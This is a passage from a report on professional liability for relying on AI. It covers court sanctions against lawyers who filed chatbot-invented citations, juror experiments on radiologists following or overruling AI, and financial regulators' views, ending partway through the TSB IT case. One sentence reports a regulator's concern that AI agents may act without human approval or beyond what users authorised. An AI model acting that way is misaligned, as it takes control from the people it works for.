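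The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* got into much less trouble, although his work was arguably worse. He had copied legal research from his client, who had used AI and had complete confidence in the results. The judges called this a "lamentable failure" but accepted that the solicitor did not know the cases were fake. One of the fake decisions was attributed to the same judge it was cited to, which makes deliberate deception unlikely. The court held that his conduct did not meet the threshold for contempt and referred him to his regulator.

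The judges decided not to pursue the trainee barrister, although her case met the threshold for contempt proceedings, because some of the facts would be difficult to settle in a short hearing. She was also very junior, a judge had already criticised her publicly, and her regulator was going to investigate. The hearing could not have dealt with possible failures by the people who trained and supervised her, and the court wanted the profession to take those duties more seriously. The judges warned other lawyers not to treat their leniency as a precedent.

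Contempt is also hard to prove. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), two people without a lawyer relied on a fake case summary that they said had come from their "legal network". The judge reluctantly decided against contempt proceedings. The pair might have known that the summary was fake, but he doubted that any judge could be sure of it, and nobody could force them to say who had supplied it. Judges can also find it hard to tell a lawyer who sincerely trusted a chatbot from one who only claims to have done so.

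### *Ko v. Li*: from no penalty to criminal proceedings

In May 2025, Toronto lawyer Jisuh Lee filed a factum (a written argument) in an estate dispute, *Ko v. Li*. It linked to four cases. Three did not exist, and in the fourth the court had decided the opposite of what she claimed, according to Thiele (2026), in *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*. She could have discovered this by clicking on the links. Justice Myers, who would later decide *Kapahi*, could not find the cases and asked her whether she had used ChatGPT, and she said she had not.

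Myers ordered the lawyer to show cause why he should not hold her in contempt. She first told him that her staff had used ChatGPT without her knowledge, and later said that a law student had done it. She apologised for not checking and promised to take courses in ethics and technology. Myers thought the hearing had achieved its purposes, and he ended the matter without a sanction because press reports of his order had already given her enough notoriety (Cook, 2025, *Lawyer escapes contempt consequences after using AI-generated case law*).

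When an investigator from the Law Society of Ontario asked Lee to name the employee responsible, she first refused, then admitted that she had written the factum herself. She had not employed a law student since the previous summer. In September she also confessed to the court, explaining that she had lied out of fear and embarrassment. She told the investigator that until Myers questioned her, she had not known chatbots could invent cases.

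Myers treated Lee's lies as a possible new contempt and referred the case to Ontario's attorney general. The counts in his letter to her concerned those lies, but the Crown also argued that she had already committed criminal contempt by filing the factum, because her failure to check it was "indifference akin to recklessness", according to Law Times' *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court*.

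The Crown's argument about the factum matters more to other lawyers than the lies do, because it was already well known that lying to a judge can be contempt. If the court accepts that failing to check citations can also be criminal contempt, Ontario lawyers could be prosecuted for conduct that would be only negligence in England.

The court had not decided this as of the latest reports. An order in January 2026 dealt only with procedure and made no finding of guilt, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ko v. Li*. Thiele wrote on 24 July 2026 that the proceeding was ongoing.

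Professional discipline was faster, and on 16 July 2026 the Law Society Tribunal suspended Lee's licence for six months and ordered her to pay $10,000. *‘Out of character’* (Mach, 2026) quotes the tribunal as "concerned" by her reckless reliance on the cases but "extremely troubled" by her lies. The regulator and Lee had jointly proposed the suspension. The tribunal noted in her favour that she had a clean record over 30 years, had almost no experience of ChatGPT, and had kept working for her client without pay after legal aid withdrew its funding.

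*Ko v. Li* shows a weakness in being lenient towards lawyers who admit fault, because a judge can reward only apparent candour. Lee received no sanction in May 2025 because her apology seemed sincere. It may well have been, but the explanation she gave with it was false, and this might have gone undetected if the investigator had not asked for a name. Myers may have had this in mind when he later sent the invented quotations in *Kapahi* straight to the regulator.

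### How much of the punishment is for lying?

In most of the well-known cases, the lawyer's behaviour after the mistake made the penalty heavier. Vaquill describes four besides *Mata*:

- *People v. Crabill* (Colorado, November 2023): a lawyer discovered the fake cases before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.
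- *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (Oregon, December 2025): after the fakes came to light, somebody deleted the citations from the filing but left in the legal claims they had supported. The court called this a cover-up.
- *Fletcher v. Experian* (Fifth Circuit, February 2026): a lawyer had to pay $2,500. The court thought it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.
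- *LNU v. Blanche* (Ninth Circuit, June 2026): the lawyers filed a motion to correct their errors but did not disclose in it that they had used AI. The court said that disclosure and an apology might have led to a lighter penalty.

*Mata* and *Ko v. Li* bring the total to six. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens across all the decisions, and Charlotin's database doesn't record whether the lawyer told the truth. Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a lawyer who promptly admits the error and withdraws the document may never appear in a written decision, while one who lies can generate several. Lawyers therefore probably conceal their mistakes less often than the reported cases suggest.

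Concealment doesn't explain every severe penalty. The New Mexico lawyer admitted that he had used ChatGPT and had not checked the brief, and the court still held him in contempt. Kumar lost his registration though nobody alleged dishonesty, while Lee, who lied repeatedly to a court and a regulator, lost her licence for six months. Some of this difference must come from the tribunals' different approaches and Lee's long clean record. But Kumar also repeated his errors the day after a specific warning, and his tribunal gave that "very substantial weight".

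It makes sense to treat lying and repetition as worse than the original mistake. The first fake citation may come from ignorance or haste. Once a judge or an opponent has pointed it out, the lawyer knows about the problem, so lying about it or doing it again is much closer to a deliberate choice.

The heaviest penalties are therefore weak evidence of how courts treat over-reliance itself. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot once, and admitted it, can usually expect a warning, a modest fine or an order to pay some costs. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers are marked as leading to a professional sanction. Some of the milder outcomes may change if a regulator acts later.

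Courts have little sympathy for most excuses for not checking citations. The trainee barrister pointed out that she might have lacked access to textbooks and paid databases. The High Court gave this very little weight, because the National Archives publishes judgments online for free.

Paying for a specialist tool is no excuse either. Legal research products that search a database before they answer still gave false information at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer versions may do better. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dealt with a lawyer who had used such a product and warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies. A lawyer who pays for a product that its maker advertises as reliable seems less careless than one who uses a free chatbot, but she still has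 to look up the case. (She might have a claim against the maker, which is a separate matter.)

### Do the penalties deter other lawyers?

Judges often give deterrence as a reason for punishing lawyers. The tribunal in Kumar's case quoted an older decision on the need to deter "any other solicitor tempted to act in the same way". At first sight, this has failed. Vaquill counted American entries involving lawyers by year in the copy of Charlotin's data that it downloaded on 12 October 2026:

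| Year | American decisions involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026 (to early October) | 361 |

At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 465 decisions, more than twice as many as 2025. The whole database, which covers many countries and includes cases involving people without lawyers, grew by about five cases a day, from 1,455 in mid-May 2026 to 2,184 on 10 October.

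British counts have risen too. The barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 76 cases by early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). His list includes suspected cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee added 24 cases in eight weeks, so the totals depend heavily on which cases are included.

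We can't infer from these figures how likely a lawyer is to file a fake citation, partly because lawyers use AI much more than they did. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of summer associates (students working at law firms over the summer) said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Those who already used it probably now use it for more tasks.

Detection has improved too. In 2023, a judge who could not find a cited case might have assumed a typo. Now she is likely to suspect AI and check the other citations. Judges may also be more willing to write about the problem, and people who come across such decisions know to send them to Charlotin's database. The database counts decisions, not fake citations, and includes some in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Its count also lags, since a decision in 2026 may concern a document from 2025.

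An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that lawyers file 100,000 documents written with AI in one year, that 1% contain a fake citation, and that courts catch and write about a tenth of those. That produces 100 decisions. The next year, lawyers file 300,000 such documents, only 0.5% contain a fake, and courts catch a fifth:

300,000 × 0.005 × 0.2 = 300 decisions

The number of decisions has tripled even though each document is half as likely to contain a fake. The courts are still worse off, because the total number of fakes has risen from 1,000 to 1,500. The lower error rate wouldn't prove that penalties work, since the AI systems might have become more accurate.

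A better test would compare lawyers with people who represent themselves. Both groups have access to the same chatbots and appear before the same judges, but only lawyers can lose a licence. If fear of discipline deters lawyers, their share of the cases should fall over time. Lawyers account for about 39% of the American entries so far. The test would be imperfect, because the two groups may adopt AI at different rates and opponents may check a lawyer's citations less closely.

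In theory, punishment should work better here than in most other settings, because not looking up a case is usually a choice rather than a lapse of attention. A fake case in a contested lawsuit also has a fair chance of being noticed, because the opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes, whereas a radiologist's errors may never come to light.

The typical fine is still too small to persuade a cost-conscious lawyer to check citations. Suppose that checking every citation in a document takes an hour, which is worth $300 to the lawyer. A $3,000 fine makes the check worthwhile only if skipping it leads to a fine more than one time in ten. The real chance is probably far lower, because many AI-written documents contain no fake citations. But publicity and professional discipline can cost a lawyer far more than the fine. If being caught costs $100,000 in lost clients and months without work,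 the check is worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 0.3%.

Many of these lawyers do not seem to have weighed the risk. Almost two years after *Mata*, Lee said she had not known about AI-invented cases. Kumar said he was unaware of recent warnings and that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was not a solicitor. Such claims are convenient, but some are probably true, and punishment cannot deter people from taking a risk they do not know about. Ontario already required lawyers to certify that every authority in a factum was genuine, but Lee still did not look hers up.

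A lawyer may also rely on AI without meaning to. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, which seemed to have come from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). The trainee barrister in *Ayinde* had suggested something similar about her own searches, but the court saw no evidence for it. A lawyer who thinks she is reading ordinary search results won't worry about penalties for misusing AI, though she should still open the case before citing it.

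News of a penalty can make lawyers more careful even if the penalty itself doesn't scare them. A lawyer who reads about *Mata* learns that chatbots invent cases, and she then has good reasons to check, since she wants to win and keep her clients' trust. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* quotes Charlotin telling AFP that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" after such a mistake, though some still win because they were right about the law. If most of the benefit comes from the news, a small, widely reported fine might work about as well as a large one. That was roughly Myers's view when he let Lee go the first time. But most lawyers who still don't check in late 2026 will already have heard the news, so a small fine may affect them less.

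Harsher penalties for the original mistake can also discourage lawyers from reporting it. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the court told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and to disclose where it came from. A lawyer who finds a fake case in her own filing will do this more readily if she expects a $1,000 fine than if she expects to lose her career. Lee blamed her lies on fear of the consequences. If tribunals start striking lawyers off for a first unchecked citation, more lawyers may stay silent.

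## Doctors who follow or overrule an AI system

A doctor who checks an AI system's reading of a scan can only compare it with her own, which may be less accurate, whereas a lawyer can look up a citation and know for certain whether the case exists. The doctor can harm a patient by following a wrong output or by overruling a right one, and people may blame her either way. Medicine has far fewer public cases than law, so most evidence about who would be blamed comes from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

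### The competent doctor and the safe doctor

A patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor did worse than a competent doctor would have done. American courts traditionally judged this by custom, requiring a doctor to "exercise the skill and knowledge normally possessed" by other doctors (quoted in Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*). Some courts now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. The two tests could lead to different verdicts when a doctor relies on AI. If most radiologists only glance at scans that the software has marked normal, a radiologist who does the same would meet the first test, but a jury applying the second might still find this unreasonable.

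American jurors usually hear experts hired by each side and have to choose between them. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive, according to Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*.

A missed tumour doesn't prove incompetence, since competent radiologists miss things too, but this is hard to explain to a jury. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote about radiology lawsuits in the 1990s. He observed that even lay jurors can see an abnormality once somebody points it out, and they are reluctant to excuse a person who was trained and paid to find it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

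A medical regulator is less interested in the injury than in whether the doctor is safe to keep working. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers British doctors, and its *Fitness to practise statistics and reports* defines fitness to practise as a doctor's ability to practise safely and maintain public confidence in the profession. Suppose an audit finds that a radiologist signed off two hundred scans without opening them, and all of them happened to be normal. No patient has an injury to sue over, but a regulator has good reason to worry about the radiologist's future scans. If a careful radiologist misses one tumour, her patient may win a large sum in court even though she is safe to practise.

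In 2025 the General Medical Council (GMC), the UK's medical regulator, assessed 13,465 concerns about doctors and closed 12,146 of them because they did not meet the legal threshold for a full investigation, according to *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors*.

### What regulators say about responsibility

Medical regulators agree that doctors remain responsible for their clinical decisions when they use AI. The most detailed recent statement of this position is the Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026). It tells doctors that AI is no substitute for their judgement and that they should check the accuracy of any output "as far as is reasonably practicable" before using it for a patient or putting it in the records. If neither their employer nor a professional body has approved the system, they must take reasonable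 steps to assure themselves that it is safe.

A lot depends on what is reasonably practicable. A family doctor can easily compare an AI-written note with the consultation she has just finished, but she can't check a risk score that a model calculated from patterns in a million other patients' records. The guidance also says that doctors should use AI only where they can accurately interpret its output for the individual patient. Read strictly, that would rule out systems that detect signs no doctor can see, which may be among the most useful. A looser reading would require the doctor to understand only what the score means and how often it is wrong.

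Under the New Zealand guidance, doctors should record AI use whenever it influences a clinical decision. They should also record their reasons for rejecting an AI recommendation if doing so has significant implications for the patient. A doctor who accepts a recommendation needs to give reasons only if using the AI was outside usual practice. Written reasons could protect a doctor later, but the rule makes overruling the AI slightly more work than agreeing with it.

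The General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* takes a similar position on doctors' decisions but says more about the other people involved. The GMC expects whoever created, tested and updated a system, "whether developers, employers or doctors", to remain responsible for that work once the system is in use. But it has no power over software companies, and a different agency regulates medical devices. The GMC can therefore discipline a doctor who trusted bad software but not the company that wrote it. The GMC also requires doctors to report incidents in which software puts someone at risk or could do so, so a doctor who catches a dangerous AI error should report it as well as correct it.

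An April 2026 report for the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees Britain's health regulators, found only limited guidance for people who use AI in health and social care. It left open how far professionals should rely on, question or ignore an AI recommendation. Doctors who sign a contract agreeing to indemnify an AI supplier could also end up paying for the supplier's mistakes. Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, advises them to be cautious about such clauses.

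In the United States, each state's medical board disciplines its own doctors. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards, can advise the boards but can't punish anyone. The federation gave California's board a presentation on AI in February 2026, according to the Medical Board of California (2026). The board has also discussed a state bill, AB 2575, that aims to prevent retaliation against people who provide direct patient care and either override or rely on a clinical AI system. As the board describes it, the bill deals with retaliation and discrimination, so it would not necessarily stop a patient from suing.

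### Why there are so few public cases

By early December 2026, no prosecution or disciplinary finding against a clinician for deferring to AI in patient care seems to have become widely known, though there may be some that attracted no publicity.

The closest case, from the Netherlands, concerned paperwork. In November 2026 a disciplinary tribunal in Amsterdam gave a doctor a warning, the mildest penalty it can impose. In 2024 she had written medical advice for a company that handles personal injury claims, using OpenAI's technology to turn notes into text, explain medical terms and sometimes draft a patient's medical history. The tribunal examined ten files and found a pattern of factual errors and poorly supported conclusions, as van den Elsen (2026) reports in *Arts krijgt waarschuwing van tuchtcollege voor onzorgvuldig AI-gebruik*. She admitted she had not always checked the AI's output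 well enough. The tribunal also found that she had breached medical confidentiality by entering patient information into the AI system.

The tribunal also criticised the company, which knew the doctor was inexperienced but supervised her too little. She had only four months' experience as a medical adviser when she started there. The poor supervision did not remove her own responsibility. The company is now suing her for €380,000, with a hearing due on 8 December 2026.

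British regulators have received their first complaints about clinicians' use of AI, according to a summary of a report by the trade journal HSJ (2026). The GMC received eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the initial stage and investigated the other two, one of which was still open in July. The nursing regulator received five referrals over the same eighteen months. The GMC's eight complaints were about 0.06% of the concerns it assessed in 2025. They allege inappropriate use of AI in general, which could mean a privacy breach or a wrong diagnosis.

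A doctor's mistake is much harder to trace than a fake citation. A patient may not know that the hospital used AI. If her tumour is found a year later, somebody has to work out whether a competent radiologist would have seen it on the old scan, what the software reported, and whether her own radiologist saw that report before reaching a conclusion. When nobody can explain why the software erred, it is also harder to establish what caused the injury and who was negligent, according to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*.

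Most malpractice claims also settle out of court without entering the public record, and those that go to court take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains. According to Berlin's figures in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, ultrasound was in use for more than ten years before its first lawsuit in an Illinois county, CT for eight and MRI for four. If AI follows a similar pattern, lawsuits over the newest systems may only just be starting. It is also possible that deferring to AI has seriously harmed few patients so far, but the lack of public cases is weak evidence for that.

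### Jurors and the radiologist who overruled a correct alarm

Researchers have tried to fill the gap with invented lawsuits. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. The participants read about a radiologist who missed either a stroke patient's brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest, which led to delayed treatment and death. They decided whether the radiologist was liable.

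One group read a version with no AI in it. The other four groups read that an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some of them also learned how often the AI made mistakes. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
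| No AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version, but the share of participants who blamed her was nearly 20 percentage points higher when an AI system had caught it. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. He found that participants who knew the AI could be wrong had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it.

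Error rates matter when a radiologist overrules an AI's alarm. As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 18 of those and 98 of the 980 normal scans. It has caught 90% of the bleeds, which sounds impressive to a jury, but 98 of its 116 alarms are false, a false discovery rate of 84%. Most of the time, a radiologist who looks properly at a flagged scan should therefore dismiss the alarm, but a juror who hears only that "the AI found it" can't know this.

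The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clears that are wrong. In the invented example it is 2 out of 884, or about 0.2%. It is less obvious why telling participants this figure should help a radiologist who missed the same bleed as the AI, because if she knew that the AI sometimes missed bleeds, she had more reason to look carefully. Perhaps participants took the figure to mean that some bleeds are hard for anyone to see.

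A second experiment by Bernstein's group, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of work matters. All 282 participants read that a 50-year-old had come to hospital with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient therefore received t-PA, a drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it alone first and then again with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times.

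AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) who read about a single reading sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) who read about a double reading. With samples this size, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points. The double reading reduced blame to roughly the level the earlier experiment found with no AI.

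This leniency is a little odd, because the second radiologist missed the bleed twice. The study did not examine why participants were lenient. They may have seen the first reading as proof of effort, or thought that a bleed missed twice must have been hard to spot.

### Jurors and the doctor who followed wrong advice

Both experiments are mainly about doctors who overrule a correct AI system, which is the opposite of over-reliance. The exception is the version in which the AI also missed the bleed. Participants blamed that radiologist slightly less often than one who had no AI (50% against 56%), so the AI's mistake did not count against her. But half still sided with the patient, so an AI's agreement is far from a complete defence.

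Tobia and colleagues tested wrong advice more directly in March 2020. About 2,000 American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an approved AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg), and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the doctor had either followed bad advice or overruled good advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame.

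Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The table shows the average ratings alongside the 2020 figures from Tobia and colleagues.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
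|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, doctors who gave the standard dose scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it, and the difference was the same for the unusual dose. In the American sample from 2023, both differences had shrunk to 0.42 points. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies also recruited people through different companies, which might explain the change. In the German groups, the differences ranged from 0.07 to 0.76 points. Some of these are small enough to be chance, but in every group doctors scored higher when the AI had recommended the treatment that went wrong.

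The unusual dose in the chemotherapy experiments was five times the standard one. This might reassure Dr Brown, the new doctor who accepted a tenfold overdose of morphine from a dosing system. But the participants were considering a deliberate choice of a personalised treatment, whereas Dr Brown had failed to notice a mistake.

The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the worst kinds of over-reliance. Judging by the published descriptions, no participant read about a radiologist who never opened the scan, or one who saw the tumour but changed her mind because the software had marked the scan normal. Doctors in the automation-bias experiments did sometimes abandon correct answers in this way. Jurors might be much less forgiving if hospital records showed that a radiologist had spent four seconds on a scan before agreeing with the AI.

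### What these experiments leave out

Mock jurors read a short text alone and give an answer, whereas real jurors listen to rival experts for days and then have to persuade each other. The patient's expert could explain how easy the bleed was to see, and the radiologist's could explain how many of the AI's alarms are false. Real jurors may also see the scan itself, perhaps with the AI's mark on the spot the radiologist missed. Berlin's point about hindsight suggests that seeing the scan would hurt her case more than reading a description of it.

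The chemotherapy studies told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm. In a real trial, the parties often dispute this, and a patient who was already very ill may find it hard to prove. The brain-bleed experiments asked only about the radiologist, so participants could not blame the hospital for its procedures or the developer for its software. A real jury can often divide responsibility among all three if the patient sues them all.

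The researchers also removed many people who had not paid attention, which no court can do with jurors. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of 2,060 participants for failing comprehension questions, although including them did not change the results. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded 43% of theirs for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to the outcome of a particular trial. The comparisons are more useful, because participants within each experiment read almost the same story, so the differences between their answers must come from the details the researchers changed. These comparisons matter even to a doctor whose case settles, since lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

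### How fear of blame can make doctors more deferential

A doctor who worries about blame has to consider both how likely each choice is to harm the patient and how likely people are to blame her if it does:

risk of blame = chance of harm × chance of blame if harm occurs

Suppose the AI's recommended treatment would harm 10 in 1,000 similar patients, and the treatment the doctor prefers would harm 8. Suppose also, using the figures from the brain-bleed experiment, that jurors would blame her half the time for following the AI and three-quarters of the time for overruling it. If every harmed patient sued, following the AI would lead to 5 findings against her per 1,000 patients (10 × 0.5), and overruling it would lead to 6 (8 × 0.75). She would therefore be blamed more often for choosing the treatment that harms fewer patients. Overruling the AI would reduce the findings against her only if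 her preferred treatment harmed fewer than about 6.7 patients in 1,000.

Tobia and colleagues separate the same two factors. They argue that a doctor who is confident enough that the AI's advice will harm her patient could, and should, let that confidence outweigh the legal protection she would get from following it. Most doctors would surely agree in an extreme case. Legal protection is more likely to affect the decision when the doctor is only moderately sure that the advice is harmful.

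Fear of a lawsuit affects radiologists differently when an AI flags a scan than when it clears one. If the AI flags a scan that looks normal to the radiologist, she can overrule it and risk a lawsuit, or she can order another test, which has almost no downside for her. Grayson Baird, who worked on both brain-bleed experiments, told Penn State that radiologists are under pressure to agree with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. As a result, patients face anxiety and follow-up tests, and healthcare costs rise for everyone. For a stroke patient, a false alarm could also mean going without a drug that would have helped. The patient might never find out, because the resulting damage would look like an ordinary effect of the stroke.

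If the AI marks a scan as normal but the radiologist sees something suspicious, fear of blame gives her a reason to overrule it, because calling the patient back is safer for her than ignoring her suspicion. So fear of blame should make radiologists too willing to follow the AI when it flags a scan, but it should not make them ignore tumours they have noticed. When the AI marks a scan as normal, they may instead not look hard enough to notice a tumour. If jurors are a little more forgiving when the AI missed the tumour too, a careful search protects radiologists from blame slightly less than it used to, which gives them slightly less reason to search carefully. This effect is probably small compared with those of ordinary automation bias and a long queue of scans.

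*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings on the images. These records would help an investigator find out whether a doctor had deferred to a wrong output, but a patient's lawyer could also use them to find every alarm the doctor had overruled.

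Worry about liability doesn't always change how doctors behave, though. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* describes interviews with staff at a British hospital service before and after it introduced AI to prioritise chest X-rays. Beforehand, liability was the radiologists' main ethical and legal concern. Some were slightly wary of disagreeing with the software at first, but they soon became comfortable overruling it, partly because they had the patient's history and earlier images, which the software lacked. The study interviewed a small group, and no lawsuit had tested their confidence. Patient representatives in the study expected people to become less tolerant of errors as they came to trust the software more.

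A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer has her own opinion to compare with it, which would help with both kinds of mistake. In the *Nature Health* experiment, reading the scan first removed most of the extra blame for overruling a correct alarm. Nobody has yet tested whether it also reduces blame when the AI misses something. Reading first also takes longer, and hospitals often buy these systems to save time.

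## Financial professionals who rely on automated advice

Lawyers and doctors answer personally for the AI outputs they accept, but when a system gives bad financial advice, regulators usually start by asking how well the firm supervised the system it deployed. Individual advisers can still lose their careers over bad advice. The most instructive case of an individual punished for misplaced trust did not involve AI, and concerns a bank executive who believed a supplier's letter.

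### Suitable advice and supervised systems

An adviser must have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the client's needs, finances and tolerance for risk. This duty applies wherever the idea came from, including a colleague or an AI system.

AI can also mislead an adviser about the product. FINRA, the industry body that regulates American brokerage firms, says in its guidance *GenAI* that the most common use of generative AI among these firms is summarising documents and extracting information from them. If an AI summary of an 80-page fund brochure leaves out that investors can't withdraw their money for five years, an adviser might recommend the fund to a client who needs the money in two. This would be an error of omission, and the adviser could have avoided it by checking the brochure, much as a lawyer can look up a case.

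The firm has a separate duty to supervise under FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to the firm's business. A firm could therefore break the rule before any client loses money, for example by giving its advisers a tool that nobody has tested.

Supervision is often the only way to find an error that an AI tool repeats across a firm. Suppose the tool recommends an unsuitable product to 200 of the firm's 10,000 clients. An adviser with 20 of those 10,000 clients has a 67% chance of never seeing a bad recommendation, however carefully she checks. A supervisor who can recognise bad advice and reviews 150 files from across the firm has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad recommendation.

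Regulators also have practical reasons to pursue firms rather than individual advisers. It is easier to prove that a firm never tested a tool than to prove what an adviser was thinking when she accepted its output. A firm can also afford to repay 200 clients, which most advisers can't. But shareholders pay the fine, while the executive who decided to skip the tests may have left with a bonus. Britain tries to address this by also holding named senior managers accountable.

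### What regulators say about AI

FINRA said in December 2025 that its rules are technologically neutral and still apply when firms use generative AI. The law firm Baker Donelson explains that a firm's obligations are the same whether a person, ordinary software or an AI tool does the task. So the firm remains responsible for compliance when the tool is wrong, as Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) confirms.

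FINRA says firms "may want to consider" storing prompts and outputs, recording which version of a model they used and when, and regularly checking for errors. Because these are suggestions, a firm without logs hasn't automatically broken a rule, but it will have trouble showing that its supervision was reasonable. FINRA is also worried that AI agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user authorised.

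The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment advisers, proposed rules in 2023 on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, but withdrew them in June 2025. The rules targeted tools that put the firm's interests ahead of the client's, so they would have done little about tools that were merely inaccurate. Advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty (a duty to act in the client's best interest), and using AI does not transfer that duty to the developer.

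The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds individuals as well as firms responsible. On 24 November 2026 it reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager has defined responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business follows the rules. An FCA executive director told MPs that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI, according to a company blog post, FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*.

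It is much less clear what steps are reasonable. In January 2026 a committee of MPs called on the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance it expects from senior managers (Regulation Tomorrow). In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in areas including governance and accountability (LawFuel, *Law & AI*, 2026). They include a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). But a lawyer quoted in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) thinks the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

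The Mills Review, which the FCA launched in January 2026 to look at AI in consumer finance, has left the regime unchanged for now, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. But the review expects the regime to come under more pressure as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them (Freshfields, 2026). A manager can more easily show that she supervised fifty advisers who use a tool than fifty thousand transactions that an AI agent completed overnight.

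Technology companies could also need FCA authorisation if their agents arrange borrowing, make payments or invest for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) adds in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that some products may need authorisation at launch and others only after they have evolved. Authorisation matters most when a consumer uses an agent directly, because there is then no adviser or bank in between to hold responsible.

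### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved their accounts to a new computer platform. SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's Spanish owner, had built the platform with the help of 85 subcontractors. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for the relationship with SABIS and had previously run its Spanish company.

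About two weeks before the move, Abarca asked SABIS for assurance that the platform would perform as promised. SABIS replied in a letter on 5 April that it expected no problems in the few remaining tests and that three of its four critical subcontractors had confirmed they were ready. The fourth confirmed on 10 April, the day the board met to decide whether to give up its fallback option. All but one of the subcontractors' confirmations mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

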